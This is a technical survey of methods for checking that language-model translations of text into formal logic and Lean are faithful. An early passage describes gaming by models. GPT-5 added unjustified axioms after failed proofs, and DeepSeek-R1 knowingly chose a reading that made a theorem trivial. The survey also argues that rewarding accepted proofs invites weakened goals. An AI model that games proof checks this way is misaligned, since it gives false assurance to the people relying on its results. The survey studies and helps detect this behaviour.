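GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after an honest attempt at a proof had failed. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for runs without them.

A simple program can detect these additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage. GPT-5 also didn't always rely on them. In the puzzle about Olympic medals in Tokyo, Lean accepted the proof that rested on the added conclusion, but GPT-5 still reported Uncertain because it identified the axiom as illegitimate. A pipeline that used only Lean's output would have recorded a proof.

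DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage. In the medals puzzle it had no need to, because it had already interpreted the premise about Tokyo in a way that made the premise identical to the goal. It wrote in its reasoning that this interpretation "would make the theorem trivial", but chose it anyway. The judge missed the error, and comparing the two stages could not expose it because the axioms were the same in both.

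Kim and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's wrong two-stage answers to its translations, but they don't classify all 111 by type of error, so it is unclear how many came from a convenient reading and how many from ordinary mistakes that happened to permit a proof.

The second-stage instructions may explain part of the increase in errors. They were to produce "a valid proof", and the only example was a successful one, although the model could still answer Uncertain. Kim and colleagues also point out that the model could not go back and correct its translation, so it may have altered the axioms to compensate. The result is therefore weak evidence against separating the stages in general.

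When the second stage is an ordinary program such as Prover9, it cannot add an axiom when it gets stuck. This prevents what GPT-5 did after its failed attempts, but the pipeline is still vulnerable to a translation like DeepSeek-R1's.

### The Goldbach conjecture with a weakened goal

In mathematics, changing the theorem can have the same effect as adding an axiom. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture. The original conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The experiment's version starts at 6 and requires both primes to be odd.

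Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the sum equal n with the requirement that a subtraction leave zero. In simplified notation, with the subtraction written in the order that fits the reported results, the faithful and weakened statements are:

```
Faithful:  for every even n ≥ 6, there are odd primes p and q
           with p + q = n

Weakened:  for every even n ≥ 6, there are odd primes p and q
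           with (p + q) - n = 0
```

With ordinary subtraction the two statements are equivalent. But with Lean's truncated subtraction, `(p + q) - n = 0` means only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even number from 6 upwards. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0 and the condition holds, although 3 + 3 is not 20. (Subtracting in the other order would give 20 − 6 = 14, and the pair would fail.)

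The proof therefore uses the same pair for every n and needs no number theory beyond the fact that 3 is prime. It adds no axioms, leaves no gaps and uses the standard definition of a prime. Karazoupis submitted it to Comparator Live, a tool for validating Lean proofs, and it passed all six kernel checks. In a separate calculation with ordinary integers, 3 + 3 gave the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested, n = 6.

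Agreement among six checks is good evidence against a bug in any one kernel, but it cannot reveal a problem with the statement, because every check takes the same statement as input. Evaluating the proof's example at n = 20 immediately shows the problem.

Because Karazoupis designed the statement to mislead, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would write something similar. But a model could easily make the mistake by accident if it copied an equation such as p + q − n = 0 from a textbook symbol by symbol. The same convention made the FormalMATH problem about two sets of numbers false and so impossible to prove, so the same mistake can either block a proof or make it trivial.

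### Does selecting for proofs favour bad translations?

A process that keeps only what Lean accepts might unintentionally collect statements like this one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that when success means the code compiles, an AI could "very easily change the semantics of the translation" to achieve it.

Their warning applies even when someone has already translated the theorem faithfully and the AI translates only the written proof. If Lean accepts the translated proof, the theorem is proved, but the written proof may still be wrong because the AI may have replaced a faulty argument with a different one. If the AI also translates the theorem, it can change what Lean proves.

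A simple calculation shows when selection would help and when it would hurt. Suppose that a model translates 100 different theorems. It translates 70 faithfully, makes 20 too strong and makes 10 too weak. Suppose also that the strong versions are false and that the weak ones are always easy to prove. The result of keeping only the proved statements then depends on how often the prover succeeds with the faithful ones:

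| Prover's success rate on faithful statements | Faithful statements kept | Weak statements kept | Share of kept statements that are mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 10 | 14% |
| 50% | 35 | 10 | 22% |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 59% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Before selection, 30% of the statements are mistranslated. Selection improves the collection when the theorems are easy for the prover, because it removes the false statements. If the theorems are hard, it also removes most of the faithful statements and leaves the weak ones. In this example, selection makes the collection worse once the prover's success rate falls below one in three. A proof of a statement that should have been very hard therefore deserves more suspicion than a proof of an easy one.

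Training could have a stronger effect than filtering because it changes what the model writes later. If a model chooses the statement and receives a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof, it earns the same reward for a weak statement as for a faithful one, usually with less work. It has no incentive to weaken the statement when someone else sets it in advance.

Bastounis and colleagues' warning is an argument about what an AI could do, and they don't measure how often it happens. Kim and colleagues' results bear on it indirectly, since they varied the instructions and not the training. When the instructions hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, a larger share of the wrong answers had unfaithful translations, and GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. The argument would predict both results. However, when the two models worked in one pass, they usually reported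 failure, even though they had an incentive to add a false axiom, which would have given them the proof they had been told to find.

A direct test would have one model translate the same theorems before and after training that rewards finished proofs, then ask people to judge every translation, including those nobody could prove. If the argument is right, the model should produce more goals that are too weak after training, and fewer that are too strong.

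## Finding out why a goal cannot be proved

When whole-problem translation failed in Canoğlu and Qara's tests, it gave a wrong Uncertain about five times as often as a wrong definite verdict. An Uncertain can have four causes:

- The conclusion doesn't follow from the text, so Uncertain is the right answer.
- The translation lost something that the text contains.
- The text relies on knowledge that it doesn't state.
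- The search stopped before the prover reached a proof that exists.

Each cause calls for a different response, and the following checks can usually tell them apart:

1. Look at how the run ended, to rule out syntax errors and time limits.
2. Test the axioms alone for a contradiction.
3. Try to prove the negation of the goal.
4. Search for a situation in which the axioms hold and the goal is false.
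5. Compare that situation with the text to find the missing link.
6. Add the link as a marked assumption and repeat the checks.
7. Translate the text afresh and compare the results.

### What the early checks establish

A failed proof attempt establishes that the goal doesn't follow from the axioms only if the prover exhausted its search. If the prover stopped at a syntax error, it never tested the goal, and if it ran out of time, the goal may still be provable. Clark and Katz build this distinction into their tool, which compares a model's formula with the readings that a hand-written English grammar allows. The tool asks the model for a correction if the formula is malformed or if a complete search found no matching reading. If the search was incomplete, the tool stops without treating the formula as wrong.

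If the prover exhausts its search without proving the goal, the axioms are also consistent, because contradictory axioms would have proved it. The separate consistency test matters when a pipeline returns Uncertain because it proved both the goal and its negation, and again after every repair. If the axioms conflict, a solver can often supply a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of conflicting axioms that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system for constraint puzzles that sends this core back to the model and asks it to reconcile the conflict with the text.

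Consistent axioms can still be wrong. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, took 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and replaced them one at a time with faulty versions. All 64 altered sets were consistent, so a consistency check would have caught none of the faults.

The fourth check requires a model finder, a program that searches for a structure in which given formulas are true. (Logicians call such a structure a "model", a sense unrelated to language models.) A structure that makes the axioms true and the goal false is a *countermodel*. Mace4, a model finder distributed with Prover9, looks for one by trying larger and larger collections of objects. If it finds a countermodel, the goal cannot be proved from these axioms, however long the prover runs.

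If Mace4 finds no countermodel, the goal may still be unprovable, because Mace4 builds only finite structures and some axioms hold only in infinite ones. For example, suppose the axioms are that nothing is larger than itself, that for everything there is something larger, and that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. No finite structure satisfies all three, because it would have to contain an object with nothing larger than it.

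What the countermodel contains usually indicates the cause:

| Result of the search | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A situation that the text allows | The conclusion doesn't follow | Keep Uncertain |
| A situation that the text rules out | The translation lost something | Correct the formula |
| A situation that only background knowledge rules out | The text relies on unstated knowledge | Add the knowledge as a marked assumption |
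| Nothing before the time limit | Unknown | Allow more time or remove irrelevant axioms |

### A worked example: can Forest survive?

A ProverQA puzzle that Canoğlu and Qara analyse combines two of these causes. It is about an animal named Forest, and 7 of its 22 premises matter here:

- Forest lives in the rainforest.
- If he lives there, he is either carnivorous or venomous, but not both.
- He has no venom.
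- If he is a carnivorous snake, he is either stealthy or camouflaged, but not both.
- He is not camouflaged.
- Any snake that has stealth or is agile is adaptable.
- If he is adaptable, he can survive in harsh environments and attract scientific attention.

The conclusion is that Forest can survive in harsh environments, and the official answer is True. GPT-5 Nano answered Uncertain, and the prover could not improve on that. Canoğlu and Qara describe how the model translated the two premises about snakes. With the other premises filled in to match, the axioms are:

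```
formulas(assumptions).
  Rainforest(Forest).
  Rainforest(Forest) -> ((Carnivorous(Forest) & -Venomous(Forest))
                       | (-Carnivorous(Forest) & Venomous(Forest))).
  -Venomous(Forest).
  CarnivorousSnake(Forest) -> ((Stealthy(Forest) & -Camouflaged(Forest))
                             | (-Stealthy(Forest) & Camouflaged(Forest))).
  -Camouflaged(Forest).
  all x (Snake(x) & (Stealthy(x) | Agile(x)) -> Adaptable(x)).
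  Adaptable(Forest) -> (Survives(Forest) & Attracts(Forest)).
end_of_list.
```

formulas(goals).
  Survives(Forest).
end_of_list.
```

The formulas parse, and the search soon runs out of steps for both the goal and its negation. A countermodel needs only one object:

| Predicate | True of Forest? |
|---|---|
| `Rainforest`, `Carnivorous` | Yes |
| `Venomous`, `Camouflaged` | No |
| `Snake`, `CarnivorousSnake` | No |
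| `Stealthy`, `Agile`, `Adaptable` | No |
| `Survives`, `Attracts` | No |

Every axiom holds, but the goal is false. The two rules about snakes are true because Forest isn't a snake, and the last rule is true because he isn't adaptable. Changing `Survives` to "yes" would leave all the axioms true, so the prover can't prove the goal's negation either.

The oddity is that Forest is not a snake. No premise states that he is, although a reader would assume so. The next step is to add `Snake(Forest)` and rerun the prover, which still finds no proof. In the new countermodel, Forest is carnivorous and a snake but not a carnivorous snake, so nothing makes him stealthy. No animal could fit that description. The fault is a compound name like `NaziGermanPolitician`, and the cure is to split it:

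```
(Carnivorous(Forest) & Snake(Forest)) ->
    ((Stealthy(Forest) & -Camouflaged(Forest))
   | (-Stealthy(Forest) & Camouflaged(Forest))).
```

This correction alone would not be enough, because the first countermodel also satisfies the new formula. With both changes, the goal can be proved. Forest lives in the rainforest and has no venom, so he is carnivorous. He is stealthy because he is a carnivorous snake without camouflage. Since he is a stealthy snake, he is adaptable, and so he can survive.

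Splitting the compound restores what the text says, but `Snake(Forest)` is an added assumption. Prover9 lets the user write it as `Snake(Forest) # label(assumed).`, and the label appears in any proof that uses it. The answer should therefore be "True, assuming that Forest is a snake". The seven corrected axioms and the assumption are consistent, since they all hold if Forest is a stealthy, adaptable, carnivorous snake that survives and attracts attention. A real run should test all 22 premises, because the other 15 could introduce a contradiction.

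Canoğlu and Qara connect the names differently, with a rule that if Forest is carnivorous, then he is a carnivorous snake. This is harmless for Forest once we assume he is a snake. But if the same rule were written for every x, it would imply that all carnivores, including lions, are snakes.

Adding a missing fact does not always change the verdict. In the FOLIO problem about take-out service, no premise states that Subway is a restaurant. Canoğlu and Qara added that fact and confirmed with Z3 that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows, so Uncertain remains the correct verdict.

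### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

A countermodel for a puzzle with 35 premises can be hard to read. In Canoğlu and Qara's step-by-step method, Prover9 checks each of the language model's intermediate steps against only the premises and earlier steps cited for it, so a rejected step leaves only a few formulas to inspect.

On the three open-world benchmarks, the models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem, and 93% of the steps passed. The pass rate was lowest on FOLIO, at 85%. Prover9 rejected 2.8% of steps that applied a single if–then rule, 21.5% of those that combined several inferences, and 28.7% of those that restated a claim in other words. Many rejections reflect poor citation rather than poor translation. In a quarter of the rejected steps that combined several inferences, the model's own explanation used a premise or earlier step that it had not cited, compared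 with 4% of the accepted ones.

A checker can also accept a step that depends on one it rejected. In the Subway problem, Prover9 rejected two steps that needed Subway to be a restaurant but accepted three later steps that depended on them. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted steps cited a rejected one. The earliest rejected step is therefore the best place to start looking for the cause.

Revisiting the model's Uncertain verdicts with the accepted steps gave these results on questions whose official answer was True or False:

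| Benchmark | First answered Uncertain | Of these: corrected | Given the opposite answer | Still Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 19.7% | 48.7% | 3.5% | 47.8% |
| ProofWriter | 18.7% | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| ProverQA | 47.4% | 48.2% | 8.7% | 43.1% |

Counting open questions as well, the new verdicts were right 90.5% of the time on FOLIO, 98.2% on ProofWriter and 78.4% on ProverQA.

These figures overstate how often the method repairs a failed translation. The initial verdict of "Uncertain" came from a model reasoning in English, which often stopped too early, and in many cases the prover only completed that reasoning. When Canoğlu and Qara left out the intermediate steps and gave the prover only the premises, it still replaced 332 verdicts, compared with 378 for the full method, and 88% of the replacements were right. In a harder test, the full method correctly answered 19% of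 the problems that both the model's English reasoning and whole-problem translation got wrong.

### Fresh translations and votes

Translating the text again takes little effort, and a vote over several attempts, like the one Olausson and colleagues used with GPT-4, can remove occasional errors. But a vote favors whichever result the model usually produces. Suppose a proof exists, each of ten translations has the same independent chance of preserving it, and the rest all give Uncertain. If the chance is 77%, as in the earlier estimate for five premises, the vote finds the right answer about 97% of the time. If it is 40%, the vote finds the right answer only about 27% of the time, which is worse than using one translation.

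A translation that differs from the majority is more useful for diagnosis than the result of the vote. If four translations out of ten prove the goal, comparing them with the other six should show which formula determines whether the goal can be proved. Hall and Eiers automate such a comparison. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each dialysis requirement five times, using a fixed vocabulary, and used Z3 to test whether the formulas were equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, they were not. Two of these requirements gave limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and the translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200. Z3 supplied that value as a concrete case, which is much easier to judge than two long formulas.

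The comparison requires a shared vocabulary, which everyday puzzles usually lack, and it misses errors that recur in every attempt.

### Sending the failure back to the model

A pipeline can automate the repair by showing the model what went wrong. The results depend heavily on what it shows. Clark and Katz took 500 translations that their grammar-based tool had rejected and allowed three attempts at correcting each:

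| Information given to the model | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Only an instruction to try again | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis | 22.8% |
| The diagnosis and formulas for acceptable readings | 62.6% |
| All of the above, plus countermodels | 61.6% |

The jump to 62.6% is less impressive than it looks because the model could copy one of the formulas it was shown. Adding countermodels to the formulas brought no further gain, but Clark and Katz never supplied countermodels without the formulas, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help by themselves.

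In another experiment by Hall and Eiers, the model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, and Z3 checked each answer against a fixed set of formal requirements. The model corrected 10% of its wrong answers after a bare rejection, 59% when it also saw which requirements it had violated, and 97% when it saw a concrete counterexample as well. Because the requirements were fixed, every counterexample exposed a mistake in the answer. When the translation itself is in doubt, a countermodel may instead show correctly that the text leaves the question open, and the model would introduce an error if told to eliminate that countermodel.

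*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a pipeline that tries to locate the fault before repairing it. A model formalizes a legal rule, translates the formula back into English and formalizes that English. If Z3 finds that the two formalizations differ, a model identifies which of the three translations first changed the meaning and explains the problem. The pipeline then redoes that translation and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

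They tested this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of rules whose two formalizations ended up equivalent:

| Rules and translating model | No repair | Repair a random stage | Start again | Repair the stage the same model blames | Repair the stage Claude blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
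| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Diagnosis helped when it was reliable. GPT-5.2 blamed the first translation in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife ones when its instructions told it to check the stages in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, its initial diagnoses blamed the first translation in 9% of traffic cases and 16% of wildlife cases. Claude's diagnoses were not always right either. A person who examined 11 failed rules without seeing Claude's diagnoses agreed with 7 of them. On wildlife rules, diagnosis with Claude did slightly better than starting again, but this lead disappeared when Amrollahi and colleagues repeated the experiment twice.

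The percentages measure agreement between two formulas, which can agree even when neither is faithful. When Claude diagnosed its own translations, it attributed errors to the third stage more often than to the other two combined. Redoing that stage changes only the copy made for comparison, so much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% may reflect better copies rather than better formalizations.

### When the added link is the error

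For any consistent axioms and any unproved goal, some extra axiom will complete the proof. That axiom could be the goal itself, which GPT-5 often added after its own proofs had failed, or the rule "if all the axioms are true, then the goal is true". Completing the proof is therefore no evidence that the extra axiom is true.

In the Subway problem, if a repair changes "some" to "all" in the premise about restaurants without take-out service and adds that Subway is a restaurant, the prover returns False. This matches the official answer, so the benchmark would count the mistranslation as a successful repair.

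Canoğlu and Qara tested a variant of their method in which the prover could use every step the model had proposed, including those that had failed validation. This variant turned 89 correct "Uncertain" verdicts into wrong definite ones, compared with 19 when rejected steps were excluded. In 72 of the 89 cases, the prover's axioms included at least one rejected step. The variant also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 306 instead of 326.

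Retranslating a problem until a proof succeeds carries a similar risk. Whole-problem translation gave a definite verdict in at most 3.7% of its runs on FOLIO's open questions. At that rate, a pipeline that made ten independent attempts and stopped at the first proof would give a wrong definite verdict on up to 31% of open questions. Attempts by one model are not really independent, so the figure is probably lower. A majority vote over the ten attempts would discard most of these false proofs.

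A repaired formula can pass every automatic check and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into temporal logic, which expresses claims about what happens over time. Its repair module repaired 87% of the outputs that had failed parsing or verification. But only 18% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference translation, compared with 29% of those that had needed no repair. The repaired formulas probably came from harder sentences, so repair may not have caused the lower rate.

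It is safer to accept a change only if the text supports it. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, automate this check for the simple sentences of PrOntoQA. In one example, according to the text, no integer is fruity and Wren is an integer, but the model wrote a rule meaning that everything fruity is an integer. The program tries reversing the rule and adding or removing "not", then keeps only versions that follow from the text. The only version left is that nothing fruity is an integer, and with it the prover can show that Wren is not fruity. With three models from 2023, the full procedure removed 88–92% of wrong answers.

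To test whether a change follows from the text, however, the program needs a correct formal version of it. McGinness and Baumgartner get one from a grammar written for PrOntoQA's sentences, but a prover could use that version directly and ignore the model's translation. No such grammar exists for ordinary prose, so a person has to compare each proposed link with the sentence it is supposed to come from.

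## Checking that a formula says what the sentence says

Comparing a formula with its sentence takes a person who can read both, and a project may contain hundreds of formulas. Researchers have therefore built checks that automate part of the comparison. Each check tests a proxy that a program can evaluate, rather than the meaning itself, so some errors go undetected.

### Proving equivalence with a trusted formula

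If a correct formula exists, a program can test whether the model's formula is equivalent to it, meaning that each entails the other. Suppose the trusted rule about Harry includes the condition `Book(y)` and the model's version omits it. The model's rule entails the trusted one, but not the reverse. If Harry reads only a bus timetable and gains no knowledge, the trusted rule holds and the model's does not. A solver such as Z3 can find this case if both formulas use the same names.

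Theorems in Lean need more care, because any two true theorems imply each other. An implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so "there are infinitely many primes" implies "2 + 2 = 4", and vice versa. The extreme value theorem and version C, its trivial variant with the quantifiers swapped, also imply each other. Mathlib already contains the extreme value theorem, so a prover with access to the whole library could prove that version C implies the real theorem without using version C.

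Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, therefore restrict what the prover may use. Their simpler test, BEq_L, runs Lean's `exact?` command, which searches for a known result that finishes the proof, and allows it to use only the other statement. A broader test, BEq+, tries up to three ways to derive statement 2 from statement 1:

1. Run the `exact?` test.
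2. Match the conclusion of statement 1 to that of statement 2, then try to prove the conditions of statement 1 from those of statement 2.
3. Establish the conclusion of statement 1 as an intermediate fact, then try to derive statement 2 from it.

The program then repeats the procedure in the other direction, and both directions must succeed. For the version of the extreme value theorem that omits "nonempty", only one direction can succeed. The faithful theorem follows from that version by step 2, because the faithful theorem assumes every condition that version requires. The reverse derivation fails because the faithful theorem requires "nonempty", which the other version doesn't assume.

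Poiroux and colleagues tested both methods on 3,752 translations that people had judged, of which 1,142 were faithful:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BEq_L | 100% | 30.9% |
| BEq+ | 98.0% | 48.3% |

Finding a proof is therefore strong evidence that two statements are equivalent, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they differ. These figures imply that BEq+ found no match for about 3,190 translations, of which about 590 (19%) were faithful. Two equivalent statements may use different definitions, or proving them equivalent may take an argument that a short list of automatic steps will not find. Showing that two formulas differ requires a case in which one holds and the other fails, and no such case exists for two true theorems, even if one is deep and the other trivial.

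BEq+ is more useful for comparing translation methods than for judging single formulas. Its ranking of 65 combinations of models and methods was close to human reviewers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the compile rate.

The trusted reference formula may also be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference formulas in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises. When the reference is wrong, a faithful translation fails the test and a translation with the same mistake passes.

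### Translating there and back

Most texts come without a trusted formula to check against. To guide repairs, Amrollahi and colleagues translate a formula back into natural language, formalize that translation, and compare the two formulas. This requires only the text and a fixed vocabulary, which people prepared in advance with a model's help.

To find out whether a pass indicates faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with its back-translation. They used a separate, small language model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. They counted a rule as having drifted in meaning if the two texts came out as contradictory or unrelated. After repair, the rates were:

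| Rules and translating model | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed the round trip were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have drifted as rules that passed, so the test is informative but far from decisive. Before any repair, 39 of the 86 rules that had drifted by this measure (45%) had passed.

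The measure of drift is rough because the small model was not trained on legal text. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. The researcher found 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, along with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults. Most failures in this small sample were therefore false alarms, probably because a later translation had gone wrong.

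The logic of the method explains why so many errors survive. If the back-translation and the final formalization were both perfect, the last formula would always be equivalent to the first, however wrong the first was. Take the rule about Harry without `Book(y)`:

- Original sentence: A person who reads a book gains knowledge.
- First formula: `all x all y (Person(x) & Reads(x,y) -> Gains(x))`
- Back-translation: A person who reads anything gains knowledge.
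- Last formula: the same as the first.

The two formulas agree, so the missing condition goes unnoticed. The round trip can expose an error in the first formula only if a later step fails to reproduce it. Suppose a model translates "All dogs bark" into a formula that means everything that barks is a dog. If the model then describes this formula as "All dogs bark", because that is the more natural claim, the last formula will have the right direction and Z3 will find the mismatch. A more accurate back-translation would have hidden the error, so better models could make the test less sensitive to the mistakes that remain.

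Failures still correlate with drift, probably because complicated sentences cause trouble at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues examined 26 rules that no repair method could fix and found nested conditions, exceptions, numerical limits that depend on something else, and concepts missing from the vocabulary.

Clark and Katz tested a similar round trip with small open models, and it failed in opposite ways on short and long sentences. On ProofWriter's short sentences, it accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of those with one deliberate error. On sentences with 7 to 10 predicates, it rejected 99% of the faulty formulas but accepted fewer than 1% of the correct ones.

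### Reaching the formula by a second route

In a round trip, the last formula is derived from the first, so it tends to repeat its errors. A second translation made directly from the sentence avoids this, but two attempts by the same model may still contain the same misreading.

Clark and Katz's FOL-Proof gets its second translation from a hand-written grammar of English instead of a language model. It works in four steps:

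1. The grammar produces up to 20 analyses of the sentence, and another program lists the possible orders of its quantifiers and negations, up to 120 readings.
2. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
3. The program pairs the names in the model's formula with those in the grammar's. It treats *saw* and *see* as the same word but does not match synonyms or split compound names.
4. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings.

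The method needs only one match to issue a certificate, so it accepts either reading of "Every student read a book". Clark and Katz wrote the longer sentences to be difficult and tested the method on 3,000 translations of them by small models. Its verdicts agreed with the reference 99.7% of the time.

A reasoning program was set to answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question itself. Every answer it gave was right, but it answered only 26% of the questions on ProofWriter, 57% on PrOntoQA and 70% on RuleTaker, a similar benchmark. Without this restriction, 87% to 99% of the answers based on the best single model's translations were correct.

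These results come from regular, mostly computer-generated English. Clark and Katz also used a language model to help prepare a profile of each benchmark's naming conventions and sentence patterns. Even so, FOL-Proof certified only 78% of ProofWriter's reference formulas and abstained on the rest. It would presumably abstain much more often on contracts or textbooks.

A certificate also shows only that the grammar allows the reading. FOL-Proof accepted some formulas in which "Some A is not P" meant that no A is P. "Some dogs do not bark" would then mean that no dog barks. Clark and Katz concede that speakers would not ordinarily intend this reading.

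Dai and colleagues keep the language model but make it write the formula in two differently built languages. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The model first writes ten ordinary formulas for a task. A program cuts these into fragments and turns the fragments into the building blocks of two new languages, chosen so that no formula has the same structure in both. For "if it is a dog, then it barks", the two languages might offer these blocks:

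- Language 1: "if it is a dog, then …" and "it barks"
- Language 2: "if … then …", "it is a dog" and "it barks"

The model has to join two blocks in the first language and three in the second, so it cannot copy the structure of one answer into the other. It writes ten formulas in each language, and the method accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

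Dai and colleagues tried this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a formula as correct if it allowed the right outputs and ruled out the wrong outputs of every buggy program they tested. The table gives averages over three model settings. "Covered" is the share of tasks for which the method accepted at least one formula, and "correct" is the share of accepted formulas that were correct, averaged over those tasks.

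| Method | HumanEval+: covered | HumanEval+: correct | LiveCodeBench: covered | LiveCodeBench: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most common formula | 73% | 37% | 49% | 23% |
| Round trip | 65% | 41% | 52% | 20% |
| Two languages | 30% | 58% | 9% | 48% |

Much of the lost coverage was unavoidable because the models' ordinary attempts included a correct formula for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The other two methods must therefore have accepted wrong formulas for many tasks.

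Around half of the formulas that passed the two-language test were still wrong. Both languages are built from pieces of the same first attempts, which may share a misunderstanding. On HumanEval+, when two formulas were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were in the same language and 22% of the time if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, using different languages lowered the rate from 10% to 6%.

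### Trying concrete cases

Disagreement between translations can reveal that the original text is unclear. One HumanEval+ task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description doesn't cover an empty word. In one of the two languages, eight of ten formulas required the answer False for an empty word, and in the other language all ten required True. The person who wrote the task could immediately settle which answer is intended, but comparing more formulas can't.

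Liu and colleagues' system, Monty, turns programmers' comments into checks. A model writes five candidate formulas, and a test generator runs the program on many inputs to see which candidates hold. A language model also describes each candidate in English and scores how well the description matches the comment, clause by clause. Monty discards candidates that score below a threshold, then keeps the best-scoring one that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. It keeps both because the program may contain a bug that the satisfied candidate permits.

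If two candidates remain, the test generator searches for an input on which they differ and shows it to the user, who decides what should happen there. For the comment about inserting an element into a list, the two remaining candidates differed only when the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for "no object". Programmers also use "positive" sometimes for x > 0 and sometimes for x ≥ 0. These two formulas differ only at 0, so the user only has to decide whether 0 should count.

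On 416 comments, 92% of Monty's answers were correct with Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 75% of the model's first attempts. With GPT-oss, the share rose from 85% to 93%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the filtering, because a question that could lead to the right formula arose only nine times with each model. The "user" was a program that looked up the correct formula, and real people might answer less reliably.

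A mathematical statement can be tested through its consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* gives the example of a theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, a stronger property. A translation that omits "closed" implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false. In the paper's method, a language model proposes statements that should or should not follow from the theorem, or imply it, and Lean tests how each relates to the translation. The method detected 89.6% of deliberately altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. On 384 translations by a model, it agreed with expert reviewers almost as well as they agreed with each other.

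The method defines faithfulness as provable equivalence, but all true theorems are provably equivalent. With unlimited time and the whole of Mathlib, Lean could prove the extreme value theorem equivalent to version C. The method can distinguish them only because it limits each proof attempt to 30 seconds and a few standard techniques, so the reported success rate depends on those limits.

It also accepted the false translation that replaced groups with monoids, because test cases can reveal only errors that affect at least one of them.

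Commercial services also ask for clarification. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a policy, such as a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy as containing formal rules and a fixed list of variables. The service translates the question and answer into logic and gives the translation a confidence score. The user sets a minimum score, and the service labels anything below it `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` instead of judging it valid or invalid (AWS, *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*).

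AWS's developer reference, *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, adds that this result can include the competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. A user can then choose between situations, as with Monty. But a misreading with a high confidence score still passes the threshold. The score also applies to the question and answer, so it does not protect against a mistranslated rule in the policy.

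### Comparing phrase by phrase

A person or a model has to compare the formula with the text directly, because none of the formula-to-formula tests does. In the round trip about Harry, the missing condition was easy to see in English, where "a book" had become "anything".

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, turn this kind of reading into a procedure. The reader links each phrase of a mathematical text to the Lean code that expresses it, marks phrases and code that have no counterpart, and then labels each link as faithful or unfaithful. The whole translation counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful.

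Checking a formula can require information from outside the sentence being translated. One example is a theorem about a vector space V from a linear algebra textbook. Earlier in the book, the author explains that such spaces may use either real or complex numbers, but ProofNet's Lean version covers only complex numbers. A reader who saw only the theorem would have no way of noticing the omission.

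Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 translations in this way, and Feng and colleagues gave the same task to eight models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best at finding defects. It was usually right about whether a translation was faithful overall, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. In 68% of those with exactly two, it found only one. When it missed a defect, it had usually failed to link the phrases concerned rather than misjudged the defect. After correcting an error that a model has pointed out, a user should therefore run the check again.

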